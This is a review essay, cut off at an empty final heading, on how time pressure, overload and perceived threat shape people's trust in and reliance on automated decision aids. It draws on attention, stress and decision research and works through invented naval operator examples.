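# How attentional overload and perceived threat affect trust in automated teammates

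## What trust calibration, overload and perceived threat mean

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Researchers also use the term for the process of reaching that match. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) trace the subject from the 1980s, when early studies found users following computer advice that was clearly wrong, to current work on artificial intelligence. Calibration matters most in cockpits, command posts, hospitals and emergencies, where people often have to judge a machine under attentional overload or perceived threat. People are overloaded when their tasks demand more attention than they have. They perceive a threat when they judge that the situation may cause harm they cannot cope with.

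Suppose a computer in a warship's operations room marks an approaching aircraft as hostile, forty seconds before the aircraft comes within firing range. The operator can accept the warning, reject it, or spend some of that time checking the aircraft's height, course and radio signals, all while two colleagues talk to her over the headset. If she rejects a correct warning, a missile may hit the ship, and if she accepts a false one, she may help to shoot down an airliner.

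In a common account of such moments, pressure leaves her less able to evaluate the warning deliberately, so she falls back on habit, rules of thumb and emotion, and her trust no longer matches the machine's reliability. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because she might evaluate the warning fast and well, or skip the evaluation and still hold accurate trust that she built up in training. She might also accept more warnings simply because checking takes longer than forty seconds, without trusting the computer any more than before.

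### Trust and reliance

Trust is usually defined as in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of depending on the agent. The review places trust and reliance at different points in a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if time and effort allow.

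Others define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still uses this definition. Lee and See object that defining trust by intention or behaviour confuses its effects with those of workload and self-confidence. This objection seems decisive for the study of pressure. If trusting a machine means following it, then hurried operators who follow it more also trust it more by definition, and no study could show that pressure changed their reliance without changing their trust.

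Lee and See's definition of trust doesn't require people to believe that a machine has intentions, since a person can expect help from a system without supposing that it means well. On a stricter view, nobody really trusts a machine. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, point out that we feel betrayed when trust fails, and that betrayal presupposes intentions, which machines lack. They add that users often credit machines with intentions anyway.

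Trust and reliance do not always go together in practice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but still relies on his advice because she decides it is her best option. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. Time pressure may therefore not always increase reliance on automation.

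Experiments also show only a loose link between stated trust and behaviour. In a 1994 study summarised by Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The users' confidence came to match the system's reliability better, but they were hardly more willing to take its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so stated reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Stated trust and behaviour also diverge among military pilots.

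In research on alarms, an operator complies when she acts as the alarm says and relies, in a narrower sense of the word, when she does nothing because it is silent. The woman in the operations room complies if she treats the marked aircraft as hostile, and relies if she doesn't check the unmarked ones herself. False alarms give her a reason to comply less and missed threats give her a reason to rely less, so a single average for "use of the alarm" can hide opposite changes in compliance and reliance.

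Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's actual capability. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. In an example from Wischnewski and colleagues, a driver overtrusts a navigation system by following it in a situation it clearly cannot handle. A person who wrongly disregards an autopilot's warning undertrusts the autopilot. Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes, whereas automation bias and complacency are behaviors. Automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to act when there is none, instead of checking other available information. Complacency means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants.

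The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows how hard it is to infer trust from behavior. Lee and See recount that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, without the crew intervening. The crew's failure to check is documented, and they probably trusted the system too much, but that is an inference.

Trust that matches the automation's capability overall can still be too coarse. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. An operator may trust a radar classifier about right on average but fail to lower her trust when jamming begins, and so trust it too much at a critical time.

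Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, define a human-agent team by shared goals, divided responsibilities and continuing coordination, and they exclude people who merely use an AI-supported tool. Many of the experiments on trust involve a person and a decision aid, which is closer to a tool than to a teammate.

### Separating the pressures

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, as described by Zhang and colleagues in a study of automated vehicles, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Learned trust comes from experience with systems, and situational trust depends on current circumstances. Pressure acts on the situational layer, so it remains unclear how far well-founded learned trust can withstand it.

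"Pressure" covers several conditions that an experimenter can vary one at a time. Time pressure means that a person has less time than she needs for the task. Task load is the amount of work the situation demands, such as the number of aircraft on an operator's screen. Perceived workload is how demanding the operator finds that work, and a veteran and a trainee at the same screen will rate it differently. Overload begins only when the demand exceeds the operator's capacity, so an operator can be busy without being overloaded.

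Perceived threat is different from objective risk, which is the chance and size of a harm, whatever anyone thinks about it. A crew breathing carbon monoxide that nobody has noticed is at high risk but perceives no threat, while a false fire alarm makes people feel threatened when the risk is low. Bodily stress, such as a faster heartbeat or sweating, often accompanies perceived threat, but it can also have other causes, such as climbing stairs.

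Researchers measure these conditions in different ways, and the measures are not interchangeable. Pearson and colleagues (2016) treated workload and perceived risk as separate situational factors and dispositional trust as an individual one. Zhang's group recorded heart activity and skin response alongside questionnaires and behaviour. In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain's electrical activity to gauge mental workload.

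Outside the laboratory, overload and threat occur together. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes settings in which people have little time, several sources of information and serious consequences, so when an accident happens, it is hard to tell which of these caused it. Online experiments, by contrast, lack serious consequences. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, offered participants 12 cents for each correct answer, which is an incentive but hardly a threat.

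### Measuring calibration

The direct way to measure trust calibration is to ask people how much they trust a system and compare their answers with its known reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues screened more than 1,000 papers and kept the 96 that assessed trust, defined or varied what the system could do, and compared the two. A study that shows only that explanations raise trust would not qualify, because nobody can judge whether the increase was an improvement without knowing the system's ability.

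Trust can usually be matched to reliability only roughly, because no point on a seven-point trust scale corresponds to "right 86% of the time". Most such studies can therefore show only that trust goes up when reliability does. Reliability also depends on the cases. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a classifier that was 86% accurate, but they picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Participants without explanations rated their trust at 4.45 out of 7 on average. Whether that is overtrust depends on whether the rating is compared with the classifier's 86% accuracy or the 50% accuracy of the advice participants saw, and the scale has no clear threshold for overtrust in either case.

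A second method looks at behaviour by measuring how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers report the two rates separately, while others add them, divide them or plot them as two dimensions. Reporting them separately can reveal differences that a combined score hides. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a statistically negligible difference, and the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

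Agreement has a further weakness, which Schemmer and colleagues set out to remove. A person who agrees with the machine may have followed it, or may have held the same view already. So they have participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and they count only the cases in which first answer and advice differ. Two ratios result:

*Relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that meet right advice

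*Relative self-reliance* = right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that meet wrong advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also use both ratios. Suppose, for example, that an operator classifies 100 aircraft as hostile or harmless, once with plenty of time and once in a hurry. For simplicity, assume that her first answers are equally good both times and that she never changes an answer that the machine confirms.

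| First answer | Machine's advice | Decisions | Right in the end, at leisure | Right in the end, in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 23 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **71** | **71** |

Her accuracy is 71% in both conditions, but she agrees with the machine on 79 decisions at leisure and 95 in a hurry. Her relative AI reliance rises from 60% (15 out of 25) to 92%, and her relative self-reliance falls from 73% (11 out of 15) to 20%. In a hurry, she accepts nearly all of the machine's correct advice when she is wrong, but also gives up most of her own correct answers when it contradicts them.

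The two ratios add up to 100% for someone who switches to the machine's answer at random. If she switches three times in ten, for example, she will correct 30% of her errors and keep 70% of her right answers. A higher sum reflects some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The operator's sum is 133% at leisure and 112% in a hurry, so haste made her worse at telling right advice from wrong as well as more compliant.

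In the real experiment, Schemmer and colleagues found a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87% when participants saw no explanations. They took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But by the same arithmetic, the two add up to 101.46%, which means that participants changed their answer about as often for wrong advice as for right. Much of the apparent discernment may have been reluctance to switch. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87% and relative self-reliance fell to 69.45%, a sum of 108.32%, while average stated trust stayed almost the same, at 4.4.

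Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when the person and the machine together perform better than either alone. Their participants did not meet this standard. The invented operator just meets it, with 71 right against 70 for the machine and 60 for her own first answers. She also meets it in the hurried condition, where she abandons twelve correct judgments out of fifteen. Accuracy counts every error equally, although shooting down an airliner is far worse than wasting an alert. Schemmer and colleagues also note that if people cannot spot a pattern in a machine's errors, and the machine performs better on average, the best policy is always to follow it. People usually perform worse when hurried, so an operator who relies more on the machine when she is short of time may be acting sensibly.

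The ratios leave out the 15 cases in which operator and machine made the same mistake, although a false confirmation may be the most dangerous outcome in an operations room. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, show that an older scoring method counts such cases as over-reliance. The ratios also require a first answer without help. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure, and 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers. An operator with forty seconds can seldom answer before the warning appears, and making her do so would use up some of her time when the experimenter wants to study the effects of time pressure.

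Some researchers ask people whether their trust is well calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users in South Korea, each of whom rated an AI system they chose. Those who trusted their system more also tended to rate their trust as better calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.631). Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, and says that self-assessed calibration may diverge from actual calibration. The two probably diverge most among people who overtrust a system, because they believe it deserves their trust and so will report that their trust is well calibrated.

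Comparing people's estimates with an outside count avoids this. In *Knowing About Knowing*, participants estimated how many tasks they had answered correctly, and the researchers subtracted the true number from each estimate. This tests how accurately people judge their own skill. To test their trust in a machine, researchers would need to compare it with the machine's record.

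## Theories of how pressure changes attention and judgment

Psychologists have several explanations for why people might judge less carefully under pressure. Some point to limited attention, some to arousal and fear, and some to how soon a hurried person stops collecting evidence. These explanations lead to different and sometimes opposite predictions about the operator in the warship's operations room. Suppose for now that she has no computer to warn her and must judge the approaching aircraft from its height, course and radio signals.

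### Limited attention

*Attention and Effort* (Kahneman, 1973) describes attention as a limited supply of mental effort that people can divide among activities. Earlier theorists had placed the limit at a bottleneck, a stage of processing that handles only one message or response at a time. Kahneman thought this too rigid because people can often follow two things at once. He accepted that tasks interfere with each other when they need the same mechanism, as two spoken answers do, but he added a general limit on effort. A driver who chats in light traffic falls silent when she turns into a busy road because the turn requires effort she had been using for the conversation.

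As a task becomes harder, the body becomes more aroused, which shows in wider pupils, and more effort becomes available. But the increase doesn't keep up with the demand, so performance gets worse. People also put less effort into monitoring their surroundings, so they react late to signals there or miss them. Both losses begin well before a person reaches her total capacity, so an operator may overlook things when she is busy but not yet overloaded.

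Trying harder may not help much. Kahneman and two colleagues offered people ten cents for success on some trials and two cents on others, with equal penalties for failure, and measured their pupils. The larger sum had a marginal effect on pupil size in an easy task and none in a harder one, whereas task difficulty had a large effect. Kahneman calls the study far from conclusive, and its stakes were much lower than those of a missile attack. His thought experiment is more persuasive. Even to save your life, he argues, you could not work as hard at remembering four digits for ten seconds as you must work to multiply 83 by 27 in your head.

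According to Kahneman, when two activities together need more effort than a person has, she tends to complete one of them. Which one she completes depends partly on her intentions and partly on lasting dispositions, such as a tendency to notice sudden movement or her own name. His theory therefore predicts that an overloaded operator will drop something, but not whether she will stop carefully evaluating her automated teammate or, for example, stop listening to her headset.

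Christopher Wickens later replaced the single supply of attention with several. In his multiple-resource theory, two tasks compete most when they use the same sense (sight or hearing), the same kind of material (spatial or verbal) and the same stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or responding). The operator can listen to a colleague more easily while following a track on her screen than while reading a message, because reading and listening both use verbal resources. If this is right, the number of tasks is a poor guide to how overloaded she is.

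### Practice and habit

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, distinguish controlled processing, which is slow, deliberate and demanding, from automatic processing, which is fast, needs little attention and is hard to stop. Well-practised responses need little attention, which gives a reason why people would fall back on habit that a theory of limited attention alone does not provide.

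In their search experiments, participants memorised one to four characters, then looked for any of them in twenty displays shown in quick succession. Each display held one to four characters. In the "consistent" condition, a target on one trial was never a distractor on another. For example, participants might always look for digits among consonants. In the "varied" condition, the same consonant could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. Performance in the varied condition dropped sharply as participants had to memorise and inspect more characters. In the consistent condition, the number of characters made almost no difference, and even the hardest version was easier than the easiest varied one.

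Because people already know digits from letters, Shiffrin and Schneider repeated the consistent condition with four new participants and two arbitrary groups of consonants, one from each half of the alphabet. At 200 milliseconds per display, the participants at first detected just over half of the targets. After 1,500 trials they detected about 90%, and their false alarms had fallen from about 12% to 3%. For the first 600 trials or so they reported rehearsing the memorised letters with effort, and later they hardly glanced at them. At 120 milliseconds per display, they still detected about 82%. Shiffrin and Schneider estimate that a deliberate search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

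Then the researchers swapped the two groups of letters, so that the old distractors became the targets. They told the participants about the swap, but the participants still caught far fewer targets than they had as beginners, because their attention kept jumping to the old targets. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time.

This suggests that habit can both help and mislead people under pressure. An operator who has learned that aircraft on a certain course are airliners will recognise them at a glance, however busy she is. But if an enemy starts to use that course, she may keep identifying the aircraft on it as airliners, even after a briefing. The experiment involved no threat, and no pressure beyond the speed of the displays. Automatic processing made people less accurate only after the rule changed. Other experimenters have since found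 that the number of characters can have no effect on search even without such long practice, which casts doubt on whether practice had produced a different kind of process.

Theorists of judgment later extended the distinction to thinking in general, separating a fast, intuitive type of process from a slow, analytical type. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh object that this division lumps together properties that need not coincide. Dual-process theorists tend to describe the fast type as unconscious, unintended, effortless and uncontrollable all at once, but an experienced driver changes gear with little effort and fully intends to do so. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that many mental processes combine properties of both types, and that nobody has shown the properties of each type to go together. Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys and colleagues replied the same year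 that most dual-process theorists do not claim that they always do. In their view, the only defining difference is whether a process runs by itself once triggered or needs working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. The other properties often accompany one type or the other but do not define it.

The reply seems to preserve the distinction, but it leaves much less of the common account intact. Having less working memory to spare implies that an operator will deliberate less, but not that her judgment will be unconscious, emotional or wrong.

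### Arousal and anxiety

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, drew on about sixty earlier studies of rats and people to argue that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues that an animal or a person uses. This improves performance at first, because irrelevant cues drop out, but as arousal rises further, relevant cues drop out too. Simple tasks need fewer cues than complex ones, so high arousal impairs performance on them less. His theory explains the Yerkes-Dodson law, an older observation that performance first improves and then deteriorates as arousal increases, and deteriorates sooner in difficult tasks.

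In one of the experiments behind this theory, people tracked a moving target in front of them while watching for occasional signals at the edge of their vision. When the experimenters raised the pay for both tasks, tracking improved but people missed more of the signals. Other researchers found similar effects from heat and humidity. An operator whose attention narrows in this way might focus on the aircraft's course and miss the radio signal that identifies it as an airliner.

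Kahneman accepts that high arousal narrows attention, but he doubts that Easterbrook's theory explains all the evidence. People in the hot room did not neglect the signals at the edge when the experimenter stressed their importance. In another experiment, people under the threat of an electric shock made better use of a peripheral cue because it predicted the signal they were waiting for. People therefore seem to neglect whatever they consider unimportant or unlikely, and training could change that. Easterbrook's theory also implies that people concentrate best when they are highly aroused, but in everyday life such people are easily distracted. Kahneman resolves this by comparing attention to a beam of light, which can be both narrow and unsteady. He considers the evidence for narrowness much better than the evidence for unsteadiness.

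Arousal affects more than the breadth of attention. Kahneman reports that people in loud noise tend to work faster and less accurately. When people watched for rare signals over long periods, noise also made them either very sure or very unsure of what they had detected, with fewer reports of moderate confidence. If threat has the same effect, an operator may lose the moderate doubt that would have made her check again.

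Later work on anxiety focuses on distraction. *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes attention guided by a person's goals from attention captured by conspicuous events. According to the paper's attentional control theory, anxiety strengthens attention to conspicuous events at the expense of attention to goals. Anxious people find it harder to ignore distractions, including their own worries, and to switch between tasks.

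Eysenck and colleagues also claim that someone who feels threatened but does not know where the danger lies spreads her attention widely, since it would be unwise to focus on one spot. This is hard to reconcile with Easterbrook's claim. Easterbrook would expect a frightened operator to miss a second aircraft at the edge of her screen, whereas attentional control theory suggests that she might notice it and lose track of the first. Easterbrook's account may hold when the operator knows where the danger is, and attentional control theory when she does not.

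Attentional control theory also separates effectiveness, which is how well people do a task, from efficiency, which is how much effort and time they need to do it that well. Anxious people often do as well as calm ones but take longer. In *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness*, for instance, participants had to look away from a cue when it appeared on a screen. Anxious participants were slower, especially when the cue was threatening, but made no more errors. Eysenck and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people also had to respond to occasional signals while doing a main task. They found that anxious people often responded to the signals more slowly but did the main task equally well, which suggests that they had less attention to spare. Anxious people did worse on the main task when the two tasks together became very demanding.

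Anxiety should therefore do the most harm when people have no spare time or effort to make up for it. An anxious operator might judge an aircraft correctly in sixty seconds but wrongly in forty. Most of the evidence, though, comes from comparing people who score high and low on anxiety questionnaires on short laboratory tasks. These comparisons show how anxious people differ from calm ones, but they show only indirectly what fear would do to an experienced officer. Measures of heart activity also mostly failed to show the extra effort that the theory predicts anxious people will make during a task.

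### Threat, challenge and feeling

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposes that individuals, groups and organisations become more rigid under threat. Amabile and Conti (1999) paraphrase its definition of a threat as an external event from which people expect harm to their vital interests. Under threat, people take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people, usually senior ones. Both changes make them more likely to fall back on the response they have learned best. In an operations room, the captain might make more decisions himself and hear fewer dissenting reports.

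Staw and colleagues place limits on this prediction that readers often forget. They expect a group to become more cohesive when it blames the threat on something outside and expects to succeed. When it blames its own failings or expects to fail, they predict less cohesion, more dissent and weaker control by leaders. In their view, whether rigidity is harmful depends on how much the situation has changed. A familiar response may be right if the change is small, but becomes dangerous if the situation is new. *Reexamining threat rigidity (2009)* applies the same reservation to emergencies and suggests that crew training can soften the effect.

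The thesis rests on a review of older work, and the work on individuals dates largely from the 1940s and 1950s. Management researchers have cited the thesis for more than four decades, but *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) finds that many ignore its assumptions and few have developed it. The paper calls for a clearer account of which threats make people rigid.

The effects of pressure may depend partly on how people appraise a situation. In Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's theory from the 1980s, people judge both what is at stake and whether they can cope. If they think they can, they perceive a challenge rather than a threat. Jim Blascovich and colleagues later linked the two states to different cardiovascular responses. The heart works harder in both, but in a challenge it pumps more blood and the blood vessels widen, whereas in a threat the vessels stay as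 they are or narrow. The same missile alert may be a threat to a trainee and a challenge to a veteran, so theories about threat may apply only to the trainee.

Paul Slovic and colleagues describe an "affect heuristic", in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by whether it feels good or bad. People who like a technology tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, although risky technologies are often beneficial, which is why people put up with them. When Slovic's group made participants answer quickly, the link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk became stronger, as one would expect if people rely on feelings when they lack time for analysis.

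George Loewenstein and colleagues argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that fear can conflict with a person's own assessment of a risk, and that when it does, fear often determines what she does. Feelings respond to how vivid and near a danger is, but much less to how likely it is. An operator who can picture a burning ship may treat a 2% chance of an attack much like a 20% chance, even though she could state the odds correctly if asked.

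Fear is also useful. Herbert Simon (1967) saw emotion as an interruption mechanism for a mind that can do only one thing at a time. Without it, a person absorbed in one goal might not respond to a sudden danger. The interruption helps an operator if fear makes her abandon a slow calculation because a missile is already on its way, but it harms her if the calculation was the only way to find out whether there was a missile.

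### Deciding sooner

Evidence-accumulation models can explain the effects of pressure without assuming fear or a second kind of thinking. In these models, a person collects evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) point out in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that time pressure may lower the threshold, so that people decide faster but make more mistakes.

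Suppose half of all approaching aircraft are hostile. The operator checks one cue every four seconds, and each cue points to the right answer seven times in ten, independently of the others. She decides as soon as the cues for one answer outnumber the cues for the other by *k*. Her chance of being right is 1 ÷ (1 + (3/7)^*k*). If *k* is three, this is 1 ÷ 1.079, or about 93%.

| Lead she waits for | Average number of cues | Average time | Wrong decisions | Harmless aircraft judged hostile if she starts with a suspicion worth one cue |
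|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 26 seconds | 7% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 14 seconds | 16% | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 seconds | 30% | 100% |

Errors increase because correct cues no longer have time to offset a few misleading ones. If a person decides as soon as one option leads by a single cue, one misleading cue is enough to cause an error. A person who waits for a lead of three errs only if misleading cues outnumber correct ones by three.

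The last column shows her judgments if she already suspects an attack and so begins one cue closer to "hostile" than to "harmless". The suspicion matters more when her threshold is lower. If she needs a lead of only one cue, she calls every aircraft hostile without looking at any of them. Haste can therefore give prior beliefs more weight even though she reasons in the same way. A researcher who saw only the faster answers, the errors and the influence of her suspicion might wrongly conclude that she had switched from analysis to gut feeling.

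It is difficult to tell whether pressure narrows a person's attention or lowers their threshold for making a decision. Narrowed attention should make them ignore minor cues in particular, whereas a lower threshold should make them use fewer cues of every kind. But this difference distinguishes the explanations only if the experimenter controls the order of the cues, because someone who starts with the best cue and stops early will also miss the minor ones.

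A lower threshold can also be the right choice. If she insists on a lead of three, she will still be undecided after forty seconds in about 16% of cases. When indecision could sink the ship, she may do better to accept a lead of two, even though she will make more errors.

### What experiments on stress have found

*Stress potentiates decision biases* applies the common account to stress in general. The usual source for this view is Starcke and Brand's (2012) review of experiments, *Decision-making under stress*. They conclude that stress affects the brain regions that sound decisions depend on, shifts people from controlled towards automatic responses, and leads them to take greater risks.

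In one experiment of this type, taking "greater risks" meant choosing bets with larger possible losses and worse average returns. In *Anticipatory Stress Influences Decision Making Under Explicit Risk Conditions*, Starcke, Wolf and colleagues (2008) told 20 people that they would give a public speech, and compared them with 20 others who expected none. Both groups bet imaginary money in a dice game whose rules state all the odds. A bet on a single number wins or loses 1,000 euros and loses 667 on average, while a bet on four numbers at once wins or loses 100 and gains 33 on average. People who expected to give a speech made riskier bets than those who did not.

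In this game the risky bet is always the bad one, so the experiment cannot show whether stress makes people reckless or worse at working out the odds. Shields (2016) warns that taking more risks is not the same as deciding badly. He also cites evidence that acute stress strengthens habits and weakens goal-directed actions, though habits can also lead to the right choice.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, only partly support the account. In 2016 Starcke and Brand, who wrote the earlier review, combined studies of stress and decisions under uncertainty. They found a small overall effect in which stressed people took more risks, sought rewards more and made worse decisions. The effect appeared when risk-taking was disadvantageous, as in the dice game, and was close to zero elsewhere. In the same year Shields and colleagues pooled experiments on the mental abilities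 that support deliberation. They found that acute stress impaired working memory and mental flexibility. Its effects on inhibition were mixed, with people becoming worse at ignoring distractions but somewhat better at holding back a response.

The loss of working memory fits the idea that stressed people deliberate less. It fits attentional control theory less well, because Eysenck and colleagues expected anxiety to affect inhibition and switching more than updating working memory. But their theory is about anxiety, and a person can be under acute stress without being very anxious.

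Timing limits how well these experiments apply to emergencies. Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013) describe two bodily responses to stress, a fast one and a slower one that releases the hormone cortisol, which peaks 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins. An operator with forty seconds to act decides long before that peak. Results from people tested at the peak may therefore apply better to the later hours of a crisis than to its first minute.

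### When quick rules serve well

All this assumes that deliberate evaluation is better than what replaces it. Hammond (1986) complained that researchers measured intuition against an analytical standard and never offered a model of successful intuition to measure analysis against. Studies of this kind can show that intuition falls short of analysis, but not that it does better.

Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules often do as well as or better than complex calculations. Take-the-best, one of his group's examples, is a rule for choosing between two options. Suppose an operator must decide which of two approaching aircraft is more dangerous. She looks first at the cue she considers most informative, such as whether the aircraft answers by radio. If only one fails to answer, she picks that one and ignores everything else. If both answer or neither does, she moves on to the next cue.

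Such a rule can outperform a complex formula because it leaves little to estimate. A complex formula gives every cue a weight, and someone with few past cases will get many of the weights wrong. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) considers the objection that the rule only looks simple, because somebody must first rank the cues, and answers that people need not work out the ranking themselves. An operator could learn it from an instructor, for example.

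According to Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, take-the-best depends on the cues a person finds early mattering more than later ones and predicting what the later ones will show. An enemy who knows which cue the operator checks first can break this pattern by imitating an airliner's radio signal.

Gary Klein similarly defended quick judgment after interviewing fire commanders about their past decisions. They seldom compared options. Usually a commander recognised the type of fire, thought of one suitable action, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and changed or dropped it only if he found a problem. Klein's model of this process, recognition-primed decision, involves both intuition and analysis because it combines fast recognition with a short deliberate check. It also suggests that a commander under severe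 time pressure would still recognise the fire but might skip the check.

In 2009, Klein and Kahneman, who had long disagreed about intuition, jointly proposed two conditions for trusting it. The situation must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and political forecasters usually do not. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel equally sure of one that has no basis. Neerincx and colleagues likewise hold that the effect of time pressure depends on expertise.

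By this standard, a naval operator may be an expert at recognizing airliners and a novice at recognizing attacks. She sees airliners every day and soon learns whether she has identified them correctly. She may never have seen a real attack, and training exercises include only the attacks that their designers have thought of. Her quick judgment that an aircraft is an airliner therefore rests on much more experience than her quick judgment that one is about to attack.

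## Theories and models of how pressure could distort trust in a machine

If the operator has her computer again, she has to judge both the aircraft and the computer's warning about it. The general theories of attention and stress apply to both judgments, but her trust in the computer also depends on where that trust came from, how often she checks the computer, and how good her own judgment is by comparison.

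### Three routes to trust

Lee and See argue that people form trust by analysis, by analogy and by feeling. An operator who uses analysis predicts what the computer will do from its past performance and how it works. If she knows that it relies on radar, which heavy rain clutters, she can trust it less in heavy rain. An operator who reasons by analogy puts the computer in a category or applies a rule, such as trusting any system that the last crew recommended. An operator who goes by feeling responds to whether the computer does what she expects, and surprises make her uneasy, sometimes before she can say why.

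Judging a machine by analogy takes less attention than analyzing it, but the analogy can rest on hearsay. In a 1995 experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms counteracted this effect. Lee and See also expect trust that rests on rules to be fragile in abnormal situations, which include most emergencies, because rules tend to describe normal operation.

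One theory predicts that feeling will take over when attention is short, because emotion can guide a person when no rule fits and she lacks the capacity to calculate. It also draws on Ellen Berscheid, a psychologist who studied close relationships. She argued in 1994 that overloaded people tend to notice behaviour that bears on traits they often think about, such as trustworthiness, and to interpret it in line with what they already believe, sometimes without being aware of it.

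Lee and See cite no experiment with machines for this claim. If it applies to machines, it suggests that overload preserves an operator's existing level of trust rather than raising it. An overloaded operator who already trusts the machine would dismiss an error as a glitch, while one who distrusts it would attribute a correct warning to luck.

A shift to feeling need not make trust less accurate either. Lee and See describe gambling experiments in which healthy people showed a skin response ahead of risky choices, and began to avoid them, before consciously recognising the risk. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes could still reason but did much worse. An operator's unease about her computer may likewise reflect real errors that she hasn't had time to count. The unease will mislead her if it comes from something else, such as fear of the missile.

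### Attention as the common cause

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. Researchers had previously treated them as separate problems.

In one model, people tend to pay a machine less attention than it needs. How strong this tendency is depends on the person, the situation and the machine, including how reliable it has been. It leads to neglect mainly when other tasks compete for attention. For example, an operator whose computer marks attackers on a radar display then looks at the radar data less often, or looks at them without taking them in. A researcher who only counts her glances would miss the second kind of neglect. Her neglect has consequences only if the computer is wrong, because she may then overlook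 an attacker it failed to mark or act on a false warning.

Two feedback loops change this tendency over time. As long as the computer is right, the operator learns that she can skip checks without consequence, and she checks even less. When she notices it fail, she becomes more attentive. The first loop operates on every uneventful watch, but the second operates only when she notices a failure, which becomes less likely as she checks less.

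In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected teams. The role of personality is less clear. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, contrary to expectation, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%.

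Lee and See describe a similar cycle, in which trust leads people to monitor a machine less, so they miss its faults and trust it more. In Parasuraman and Manzey's cycle, however, competing tasks can also reduce monitoring. For example, an operator may stop checking a computer she only half trusts because her colleagues keep talking to her over the headset.

An operator who seldom checks a reliable machine may be behaving sensibly. Lee and See mention Neville Moray's argument that such operators may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Checking a display every ten seconds for a fault that occurs once a year would waste attention needed for other tasks. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should check and show that she checks less often than that.

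### Four ways for trust to go wrong

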